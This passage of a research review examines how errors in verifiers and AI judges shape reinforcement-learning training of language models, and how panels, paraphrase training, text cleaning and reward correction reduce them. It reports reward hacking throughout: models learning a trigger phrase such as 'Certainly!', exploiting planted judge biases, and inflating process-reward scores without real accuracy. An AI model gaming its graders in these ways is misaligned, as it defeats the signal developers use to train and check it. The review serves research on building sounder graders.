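The near-miss rule accepts answers on both sides of the right one. Egashira and colleagues halved this range, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below. The full rule accepts every wrong answer that the halved rule accepts, and others too, so the halved rule starts with a lower false-positive rate and is the better verifier by any overall measure of error. But it led to worse results, especially for OLMo, which collapsed under the halved rule after only stalling under the full one.

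As a toy example, suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's answers scatter around whatever value it aims for, with a standard deviation of 3. The table shows how often the verifier accepts them.

| Model aims for | Accepts 90 to 110 | Accepts 100 to 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 105 | 95% | 90% |

Under the symmetric rule, the right answer is the safest target because it lies in the middle of the accepted region. The rule is too generous, but training on it doesn't push the model away from the right answer. Under the one-sided rule, a model that aims for 100 loses half its reward and can recover most of it by aiming too high. The one-sided rule has less total error, but because all of it is on one side, training rewards aiming for a wrong answer instead of weakly rewarding the right one.

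The researchers also interpret their result as systematic pressure to overestimate or underestimate. A language model's arithmetic mistakes do not follow a bell curve, since one wrong digit can change a sum by 0.001 or by 1,000, so the table shows only the direction of the pressure. The pressure exists only while the model makes mistakes, because both rules accept an exactly right answer. The most direct evidence would be the model's signed mean error during training, which should drift towards the open side.

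This is the clearest case so far against judging a verifier by its error rate. The one-sided rule would have scored better in an audit that counted false positives before training.

### Occasional correct feedback

Egashira and colleagues tested whether a little accurate checking could undo the damage by switching between the faulty verifier and a correct one. In the cases that had plateaued, using the correct verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. In the "python" case, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the correct verifier on every second step.

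The model usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, for instance by writing "Certainly!" before a properly worked sum. The faulty verifier then accepted every response and gave no learning signal, so all of the signal came from the correct verifier. A developer who checked only whether the trigger had disappeared would wrongly conclude that the remedy had failed.

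### Holding the amount of error fixed

The one-sided test changes both the size and the position of the error region. To isolate direction, a study needs to hold total error constant. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* does this for self-rewarding training, in which the model's own outputs supply the reward. In a common version, the model answers a question several times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority.

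The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems and added errors to the correct rewards. They separately varied how many rewards were wrong, how the errors were split between false positives and false negatives, and how closely the errors followed the model's own current answers. For the same number of wrong rewards, final accuracy was higher when more of them were false negatives. A false negative weakens the push towards a right answer, while a false positive pushes the model towards a wrong one.

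Some of this effect may come from J, because the same number of errors produces different error rates depending on how often the model is right. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and there are 10 errors. If all ten are false positives, they affect half of the 20 wrong answers and J is 0.5, whereas if all ten are false negatives, they affect an eighth of the right answers and J is 0.875. Below 50% accuracy, false negatives lower J more. The model started at about 42%, so false positives would have lowered J more for most of a successful run. Matching total error therefore does not fully isolate the effect of direction. Rad and colleagues matched J instead and still found false positives more harmful, although their comparison rests on a gap of 1.4 points.

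The third control was how much the rewards depended on the model's own answers. Rewards that closely followed the majority answer sped up learning when that answer was right but reinforced the mistake when it was wrong. The more confident the model was in a wrong answer, the more of its answers earned the undeserved reward.

In a follow-up, the researchers trained with majority-vote rewards and corrected some of them as training went on:

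| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the false positives helped about as much as correcting every false negative, but the two groups are not the same size. Suppose the right answer is 15, and four of eight answers are 12, three are 15 and one is 17. The majority rule wrongly rewards the four 12s and wrongly rejects the three 15s. Whenever the majority answer is wrong, there are at least as many false positives as false negatives, because the majority answer is by definition the most common. The follow-up shows which errors hold back this kind of training in practice, but the experiment with matched totals is better evidence on whether a single false positive does more harm than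 a single false negative.

### Errors in real graders

Researchers planted most of the errors described so far on purpose. Graders in actual use have produced both disasters and non-events.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution as well as or instead of its final answer. They first rephrased solutions or made them wordier, as in the tests described in earlier sections, and the vast majority of scores changed by less than 0.1. This suggests that the models were largely free of stylistic bias.

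Then they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. The reward climbed above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The researchers attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style, which Gupta and Joshi describe as the part that disappears when someone rephrases the responses. Given the low accuracy, little of the other 57% can have been real improvement either. Training against one grader produced elaborate but flawed reasoning, while training against another, which scores a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step, led the model to avoid mistakes by writing almost nothing.

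A grader whose signed mean shift is close to zero on ordinary solutions can still reward style in the solutions that training produces.

Weak unit tests for code gave the opposite result. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 beginners' Python tasks. One was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using a separate set of about 105 per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. On new tasks, the model trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.2 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.4 to +0.7. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap of up to 1.5 points would count as harmless. Two other small models gave similar results.

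These errors are as persistent as the "Certainly" rule, since a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. Yet the models did not learn to exploit these errors more often. The share of undeserved rewards was at its long-run level within the first few steps, then stayed flat for two of the models and fell for the third. The models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs before any training. A likely reason is that there was no general habit to learn. "Certainly" is rewarded on every question, whereas a wrong program that passes the tests on one task gets no reward on the next. The runs lasted only 400 steps, with a continuation to 800, and Zhang rightly makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

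Gupta and Joshi report several cases in which AI judges failed much more completely, accepting the trivial or empty responses that models ended up giving. Models also exploit more ordinary biases. In one experiment, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and the models in training exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit. In another experiment, the share of newly credited rubric points that the answer did not deserve grew from 39% to 65% during training against a weak medical judge, so an error rate measured at the start would have been badly out of date by the end.

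A judge's overall accuracy still gives some indication of whether training with that judge will improve a model. In one comparison, training made the model worse when the judge's accuracy was 81% or less and better when it was 92% or more.

### Why studies of noisy training disagree

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, conclude that an imperfect verifier is not good enough, contrary to some other researchers. They challenge an earlier study which reported that a model trained on entirely wrong answer keys came within 5% of one trained on correct keys. When they rechecked the supposedly wrong keys, they found that 16.4% were right.

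After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 and 10 points lower on the AIME than the same model trained on clean data, no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. They found no safe level of error. Averaged over five benchmarks, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the answer keys wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

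Unlike a random flip, a wrong answer key rejects every right answer to its question and accepts one particular wrong answer, so J is negative for that question. The wrong keys in this study also came from the model's own mistakes, which made them easy for it to match, and it earned 149% more reward on them than on correct keys.

Training on wrong keys alone left the model slightly more accurate on first attempts than before training, although it solved fewer problems when it had several tries. If the sign of J on each question fully determined the outcome, this training should have destroyed the model's accuracy, as J = −0.1 did in the coding experiment. It probably didn't because the model can reuse the required format on the next problem, but not the wrong answer to the last one. When a verifier prefers wrong answers of every kind, by contrast, any habit that spoils an answer is rewarded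 on every question.

The type of error therefore explains much of the conflict, as Gupta and Joshi argue. Random flips mostly weaken the signal, while wrong keys replace it with a different one. But the disagreement is also partly about wording, since similar losses are called "tolerable" in one case and "destructive" in the other. Flips on 40% of questions, a result that counts as evidence of tolerance, lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points. With half the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang found that five improved versions of GRPO did about as well as the original and scored a little over 3 points below clean training on the same benchmark. The models differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

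In the same paper, Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made unintentionally. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the originals than after training on the corrected versions.

That range of sizes is unusual. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, few go above 32 billion parameters, and most use mathematics problems. One of the most popular combinations, Qwen2.5-Math-7B tested on MATH-500, is also suspect because the model had probably seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Completely random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4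 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for Llama or OLMo models, so apparent tolerance of bad rewards on that benchmark may partly be memorization. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the errors made by graders of agents, which carry out long tasks over many steps, but no study that trained a model on those errors.

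## Training on errors that reject right answers

A false rejection is often less dangerous than a false acceptance, because it withholds a reward rather than giving one for a wrong answer. But one large experiment found that a dozen false rejections can make a model stop answering a whole kind of question.

### Why false rejections look safer

The idea is older than AI judges. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reported that a learning agent tolerated missing rewards much better than undeserved ones. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge did better without a reward for following instructions than with one that contained false positives. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that optimization can move towards wrong answers that earn high rewards.

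A model can also learn to avoid whatever triggers a false rejection. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, one model switched to Chinese when the verifier rejected every answer in English. Many false rejections by real checkers should be easier to avoid. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found that two configurations of a popular mathematics checker rejected 37% and 50% of correct answers that differed from the key only in white space, punctuation or similar details. If a full stop at the end caused a rejection, a model could learn to leave it out, although Xin did not train any models to test this.

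Even an avoidable rejection can prevent a model from learning from a hard question. If a group of eight answers contains only one right answer and the verifier rejects it, the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 5,000 difficult mathematics problems. In one example from the training runs, the verifier found no right answer for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% when other language models checked the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting the false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

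### Twelve verdicts about former states

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied rejections that a model could not avoid by rewording its answer. In 814 training runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only if the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 separate test questions. The graders included an answer key, five AI judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters that saw no reference answer, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

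The five smaller judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct. With a threshold of 0.5, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and the models learned to answer nearly everything. The researchers therefore raised the thresholds. At the setting this report calls moderate, a judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does. At the strict setting, it accepts about 35%. On the PopQA dataset, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a judge that accepts only 35% must reject more than half of the right ones. For example, Qwen3.5-9B gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, which fell below the strict threshold of about 0.98.

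Right answers about states that no longer exist fell below the threshold especially often. The PopQA training set had 17 questions about the capitals of such states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and Qwen3.5-9B at the strict setting rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of 187 other former-state capitals that it had known, but for only 1% of the 65 present-day capitals in the same test.

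Yue and Vance tested whether the twelve verdicts caused this by copying a judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changing only the grader's verdicts on those twelve answers. The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that the models then refused.

| Rejections copied from | Rejected of the twelve | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, moderate | 0 | 5% | not tested |
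| Qwen3.5-9B, moderate | 12 | 90% | not tested |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, strict | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, strict | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, strict | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, strict | 12 | 97% | 76% |

The moderate result is clearer than the strict one. All three runs with the twelve answers rejected ended at 79% or more, and all three runs with them accepted ended at 13% or less. Each strict figure comes from two runs, and the results vary more. With none of the twelve rejected, one Llama run refused 9% of the capitals and the other refused 54%.

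The rewards may partly explain the jump between zero and four rejections. If the grader accepts all twelve right answers, answering the 17 questions gives an average reward of 12/17, or 0.71, which is higher than the 0.5 for "I don't know". If it rejects four, the average falls to 8/17, or 0.47, and refusing gives a slightly higher reward. But this cannot be the whole explanation. At the moderate setting, Mistral-Nemo and OLMo-2-13B each rejected five of the twelve, yet Llama refused 38% of the capitals after training with Mistral-Nemo and only 7% after training with OLMo-2-13B. An expected-reward rule that Yue and Vance tested also failed to explain the differences between judges.

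### Patterned and random rejections

Strictness alone could make a model refuse more often. As a control, the researchers trained models with an answer key that also rejected right answers at random, and compared runs with similar overall rates of "I don't know". These are the shares of known former-state capitals that Llama refused:

| Judge | Moderate: judge | Moderate: random | Strict: judge | Strict: random |
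|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 5% | 98% | 54% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 38% | 4% | 94% | 59% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 3% | 3% | 91% | 43% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 7% | 2% | 89% | 46% |

At the moderate setting, two of the four judges caused a large loss that random rejection did not. Individual runs with these two judges ranged from 10% to 68%, so the averages are imprecise. At the strict setting, random rejection also caused a considerable loss, so the pattern of the judges' errors accounts for only part of the loss.

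The random control drew a new verdict each time it graded an answer. In another control, the grader always rejected answers to the same arbitrarily chosen questions, and it rejected as many questions as Mistral-Nemo did. Llama then refused to answer 95% of the questions about capitals of former states, but also 60% of those about present-day ones. Arbitrary but fixed rejections can therefore be just as destructive, although they did not make the model single out former states.

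The trained models also distinguished between former-state and present-day capitals more sharply than their judges did. At the strict setting, OLMo-2 rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama had right and 46% of the present-day ones. The Llama models trained with it refused 89% of the former-state capitals and 5% of the present-day ones.

A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem, because averaging cannot remove a bias that the judges share. At the strict setting, the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and Qwen2.5 refused 85% of the former-state capitals and Llama 95%.

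### Why the overall figures missed it

Llama knew only 11 former-state capitals among the 750 ordinary test questions. Refusing all of them would raise the overall refusal rate by 1.5 percentage points and lower the average reward by 0.7 on a 100-point scale. Other changes can easily mask a difference of that size. In the moderate experiment, the models that had lost the category said "I don't know" to 6% of the test questions, and the models that had kept it did so for 8%. The models that had lost the category averaged a reward of 71.4, compared with 74.1 for the others. Yue and Vance had expected a smaller gap, but a single average isn't enough to identify which questions caused it.

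The strict judges also shifted refusals from some kinds of question to others without increasing the total. Across all three datasets, models trained with these judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 test questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejection.

The trained models could still name most of the capitals they had refused to give. Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" and similar refusals while the models wrote, which forced them to give another answer. For the strict judges, 95% of Llama's forced answers about the refused former-state capitals were right, as were 90% of Qwen2.5's. Most were the same answers as before training. The training had mainly changed whether the model answered, so a knowledge test that does not allow refusals would also miss the problem.

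The damage was worse in a few runs on another dataset, NQ-open, where the answer key itself marked 37% to 39% of right answers as wrong, across all kinds of question. In four of six Qwen2.5 runs, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, these models got only 4% of questions right, down from 26% before training.

### What carried over to new questions

To measure how far each kind of grading error spread, Yue and Vance divided its effect on new questions by its effect on the training questions. A value of 0 means the effect was limited to the training questions, and 1 means it carried over fully to new ones.

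| What the grader did | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rejected right answers to an arbitrary half of each kind of question | 0.04 |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges were less likely to accept | 0.09 |
| Rejected right answers in a strict judge's own pattern | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejected right answers to eight kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

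Training on a verdict about a single answer hardly changes how a model answers other questions. A model could memorise a wrong answer that a judge had rewarded, but it gave that answer only to the same question. Correct verdicts also had little effect on other questions. Models trained with the answer key or Claude Sonnet as the grader were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model was when it produced 32 answers to each question and abstained where they disagreed most. The graders' knowledge added about one corrected answer per hundred questions.

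Because so little knowledge carried over, the researchers could replace the grader with agreement among the model's own answers. They rewarded each model for the answer that at least 20 of its 32 attempts before training agreed on, or for "I don't know" if there was no such answer. On average, models trained this way scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, and they refused only 9% to 11% of the former-state capital questions. The method worked less well for Qwen2.5 on one dataset, where the model was often confidently wrong.

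The form of answers did carry over to new questions, and training with a grader that accepted long wrong answers led to longer answers in all eight runs. Such changes can help, as when Llama, after training with OLMo-2, answered NQ-open questions in full sentences and corrected about a third of its earlier mistakes among the questions it answered.

Both false rejections and false acceptances spread when the error depended on a feature the model could detect in a new question or in its own answer. The results do not show that false rejections spread more. A direct comparison found a difference of 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.27.

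Besides questions about former states, the training also affected questions asking which country a place is in. Llama refused 83% of these, although it had given the right answers with high confidence before training. It refused 42% after training with equally strict random rejection and 3% after training with the answer key. This loss of right answers occurred at the strict setting but not at Llama's moderate one.

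### Rejections a model can and cannot escape

In the arithmetic experiments, the model could avoid rejection by giving the right number in another format or language, and so be rewarded for correct work again. But it can't change the subject of a question. If the judge rejects "Constantinople" because the question is about a former state, the Ottoman Empire, rewording the answer may not help.

That accounts for part of the difference between the two results, and the rest is due to "I don't know" earning a reward. Suppose a model produces eight responses to a question about Rome, seven with the right answer and one "I don't know". If the judge rejects the right answers, the rewards are seven zeros and one 0.5. Under GRPO, the refusal gets an advantage of 2.65 and each right answer gets −0.38, so training encourages the refusal. If "I don't know" also earned 0, all eight rewards would be equal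 and the model would learn nothing from the question. Egashira and colleagues expect the same outcome when a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, so the model's performance there would plateau rather than decline.

Rejecting every right answer is therefore most harmful when some worse response is accepted. A refusal may be one such response, and models can learn to refuse because of harmless features of a question. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a similar problem in safety training, where models learn to refuse harmless requests that share innocent wording with harmful ones.

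### What this could mean for dialect and format

Nobody has tested whether a judge that marks down a dialect or a format produces the same kind of loss. The answer probably depends on where the dialect or format appears. If the judge penalises informal English in the model's own answers, as the essay graders described earlier did with students' work, the model can switch to formal English. It would keep its knowledge but might stop writing informally even when a user asks it to. A penalty on bullet points or plain text should work the same way, and the results on answer length suggest that the habit would spread to new questions.

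A judge that gives lower scores whenever the *user* writes in a dialect is more worrying. The model cannot change how the user writes. If every response lost the same number of points, the penalty would cancel out within each group of responses. But if full answers lost points and refusals or vague replies did not, training could teach the model to give less help to people who write in that dialect. Average helpfulness might hardly change if they made up a small share of users.

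There are good reasons not to assume that this happens. The judges in the experiment had a high threshold, which turned small doubts into outright rejections, but a penalty of half a point on a ten-point scale may never make refusal the better choice. The effect also depended on how many right answers were rejected. When graders rejected 80% of the right answers to a kind of question, refusals of new questions of that kind rose by 39 percentage points, compared with 10 points when they rejected 50%. All the main results come from short factual questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the effect was weaker in smaller models. Yue and Vance also looked for a similar pattern in open-ended requests, using two judges and ten categories. The judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in any category, so the researchers had no pattern to train on.

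## What reduces a directional shift

A remedy can reduce the scatter in a judge's scores, the signed mean shift, or both. Repeated scoring reduces only the run-to-run part of the scatter and leaves the mean shift unchanged, and ten runs take ten times as much compute as one. A panel of different judges can also reduce the mean shift, but only if its members' scores shift in different directions.

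### Panels of judges

When a panel averages its members' scores, its mean shift is the average of their mean shifts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured such shifts by showing five judges pairs of answers with the same content. In some pairs, one answer used Markdown and the other plain prose. In others, one answer was about 2.8 times as long, mostly because of filler. The table gives the share of verdicts for the Markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other one, so an unbiased judge would score 0. The last row is this report's own calculation.

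| Judge | Markdown | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Average | +0.53 | +0.18 |

The length biases of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 would nearly cancel out, averaging +0.06. The Markdown biases of all five models are in the same direction, and adding any of the other four to GPT-4o would increase the bias.

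Judges can also share errors on individual answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat each score as the answer's quality, plus an offset for the question, plus an error specific to the answer. The offset cannot affect which answer wins. If each of k judges has an error variance of σ², and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, then

variance of the average error = σ²(1/k + (k − 1)ρ/k)

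The first part shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. The second part approaches ρσ², which no number of judges can remove.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives a realistic value for ρ. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the judges' errors.

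In the earlier example, quality is Q, each judge's score is Q + 2e, and the system picks the best of 16 answers. This table assumes that the shared error does not itself lower quality.

| Panel | Variance of the average error | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 4.00 | +0.79 |
| Nine judges, independent errors | 0.44 | +1.47 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.39 | 1.83 | +1.05 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.39 | 1.56 | +1.10 |

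The nine correlated judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges would raise expected quality by at most another 0.05. These figures are only illustrative because Kohli's correlation comes from right-or-wrong labels instead of scores.

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate can also favor candidates whose scores are inflated by the shared error. For light-tailed errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, apart from the question's offset, where v bounds the spread of the panel's average error (for normal errors it is the variance above) and n is the number of candidates. Enlarging the panel lowers this limit only until the shared part dominates v, while adding candidates keeps raising it.

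In Kohli's main test, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction that people did not, so part of the shared error had a clear direction.

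Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature hardly changed the correlation, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 0.46. Choosing judges from different companies did not eliminate the correlation either, as the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Established ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

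Panels still have some value. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Together, the five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models on average, and they overrated their chosen answer by less. No weighting rule clearly beat a plain average. But the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, which left little room for differences between methods.

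### Why agreement is not evidence of accuracy

A panel's scores cannot reveal an error that all its judges share. Suppose five judges each add a point for bullet points. Five accurate judges would give the same scores if bullet points really made answers a point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that any shared error can be moved into the definition of quality without changing any score. This is why the five-judge vote on factual questions could keep its blind spot for former states.

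Detecting a shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the panel. A good test is to have the panel score two versions of an input that differ only in surface features. The two versions have the same content, so their true quality is equal, even if it is unknown, and any average difference in the panel's scores must be error. Comparing the panel with one stronger judge is less reliable, because that judge's own random mistakes look like an error the whole panel shares.

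### Prompts and swapped orders

Some shifts can be cancelled by averaging them with an equal shift in the opposite direction. If a judge sees every pair of answers in both orders, each answer comes first once, and averaging the results removes any constant bias towards the first position. This doubles the number of judgments and does little to reduce other biases. In Soumik's tests, for example, swapping the order changed the preference for Markdown by at most 0.06.

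The rule for combining the two verdicts also affects accuracy. Soumik recorded a tie whenever the verdicts disagreed. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better, this rule lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points because it discarded correct verdicts.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the Markdown preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. A prompt that combined reasoning with a rubric and judging the answers in both orders raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. The same prompt also slightly raised Claude's Markdown preference, to 0.73, so a judge can agree with people more often without becoming less biased.

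### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to correct the reward model itself. They had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each answer in a set of human-rated answers, then trained a reward model with the loss

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where s is the human rating, y the original answer, ỹ its paraphrase, and α = 10. The first term rewards accuracy. The second is a penalty on any difference between the two versions. Averaged over many answers, that penalty equals the squared mean shift plus the variance of the changes, so it acts on both directional shifts and scatter.

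The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way, on the original RewardBench pairs and on the altered pairs of reWordBench.

| Questions | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
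| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The smaller drop in accuracy overstates the benefit. For Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, but 3.1 points came from lower accuracy on the original pairs and 4.3 from higher accuracy on the altered ones. On Safety, the new model was less accurate on both, so its smaller drop is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the training data had no specific safety examples.

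Adding the paraphrases as extra examples with the same rating reduced accuracy on the original pairs by less, but it was also less effective. On Chat, accuracy on the original pairs fell only to 93.0%, and the drop shrank to 12.2 points.

The benefit extended to changes absent from the training data, such as typos and irrelevant text. For paraphrases themselves, the drop in ranking accuracy shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points on Chat but grew from 4.9 to 5.5 on Reasoning. All these figures measure ranking accuracy, so they do not show how much of the signed mean shift disappeared.

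Wu and colleagues also used both reward models to choose the best of 64 answers and to select answers for further training. Outputs obtained with the new model won up to 59% of the comparisons. Llama-3-70B judged these comparisons and had also written the paraphrases, so its own preferences could explain part of the advantage. Controlling for length did not change the overall result, but nobody repeated the comparison with human raters.

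### Equal scores and correct scores

A reward model can give two versions of an answer the same score and still be wrong. A model that gave every answer a 5 would incur no penalty for inconsistency. Only the accuracy term prevents this, and it inherits any bias in the human ratings. If people overrated long answers and the paraphrases kept the original length, a reward model could satisfy both terms and still favour long answers. When a paraphrase accidentally drops a "not", the consistency penalty trains the model to ignore a real error.

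A reward model should also respond to changes that matter, not only ignore those that don't. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces CROME, which trains reward models to do both. A language model lists the qualities that should determine the score, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of those qualities. For example, in an explanation of why pasta cooks slowly on a mountain, it might change "the air pressure is lower" to "the air pressure is higher". The reward model learns to prefer the accurate version.

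For the other half of the training, CROME places two answers under an unrelated question. Neither pasta answer is any use to somebody who asks who wrote *Hamlet*, so the pair counts as a tie. With Δ as the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½[ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.81 when they are one point apart and 1.55 when they are three points apart. The method doesn't require a list of surface features to ignore, and it avoids paraphrases, which can alter the content.

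With Gemma-2-9B as the starting model, CROME raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% under standard training to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, reached 82.5%. CROME was the most accurate on 21 of 23 surface changes. But its accuracy fell by a relative 19.8% from original to altered pairs, close to RRM's 21.5%, so most of its advantage over RRM on altered text came from its higher accuracy on the original pairs. When CROME and the standard reward model each chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 rated CROME's choice better 44.8% of the time and the standard model's better 21.9% of the time, with ties in the rest.

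Unlike Wu and colleagues' penalty, CROME improved robustness without lowering average accuracy on unaltered text. It still did worse in some categories, and one version scored 3.3 points below RRM on Chat Hard. The two groups' figures cannot be used to tell which method is better, because the groups used different training data and starting models, and Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct reWordBench, which was not public.

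Training on ties under unrelated questions may not fully remove a reward model's preference for longer answers. The model could learn to check whether an answer is relevant and still favour length among the relevant ones. Adding pairs with the same content but different lengths under the right question would address length specifically, but someone would first have to suspect that length was affecting the scores.

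### Cleaning the text before judging

Another option is to remove surface differences before the judge reads the text. If this makes both versions identical, both the mean shift and the item-to-item scatter disappear. A short program can strip Markdown codes and extra blank lines with very little computation. It can also delete code comments, including the "correct code" comment that misled judges in the tests by Moon and colleagues. Cleaning the text during training also prevents the judge from rewarding the removed features.

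Soumik recommends standardising the format before judging but did not test it. *RealMath-Eval* tested rewriting on 72 student solutions that the judge had mismarked by at least two points. After the researchers put each solution into a standard format without changing its logic, the mark was still at least two points off in 88.9% of cases and exactly right in 2.8%. This small improvement may be partly luck, because some of the worst errors would shrink on any second run. The judges apparently struggled more with the students' reasoning than with its presentation. Standardising the format cannot fix that, but it might still work well against typos.

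Cleaning can remove something relevant. A language model that tidies "2x = 8, so x = 6" may turn it into a correct solution. In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly, and the rewrite "she is working" loses this meaning. Changing the indentation of a Python program can change what it does. A developer can test a cleaner by giving it texts with small, genuine errors and counting how many of the errors remain.

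If presentation should count for something, the judge can score content on the cleaned text and presentation on the original. This doubles the number of calls but keeps spelling errors from lowering the content score.

### Subtracting a known error

If a judge takes 0.6 points off essays with typos on average, adding 0.6 back to the scores of only those essays removes the mean shift but none of the scatter. Most of the effort goes into the study needed to measure the shift.

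Subtracting the average shift from every score fails when the shift varies. In tests by Xu and colleagues, inserted citations raised one judge's scores on medical questions and lowered them on social reasoning puzzles, with an average effect close to zero. Subtracting that average would leave both errors almost unchanged. Separate corrections for each type of question could work, but each would need enough texts for a reliable estimate.

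For verifiers, the equivalent is to correct the reward for known error rates:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

where J = 1 − FPR − FNR, as before. With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, an accepted answer gets 1.14 and a rejected one −0.29. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers 0, just as they would from a perfect verifier. Dividing by J also magnifies the noise, tenfold if J is 0.1. Gupta and Joshi note that the correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

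Another version needs only the false-negative rate, which developers can estimate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. In an experiment where the errors depended on answer format, this version raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With existing verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

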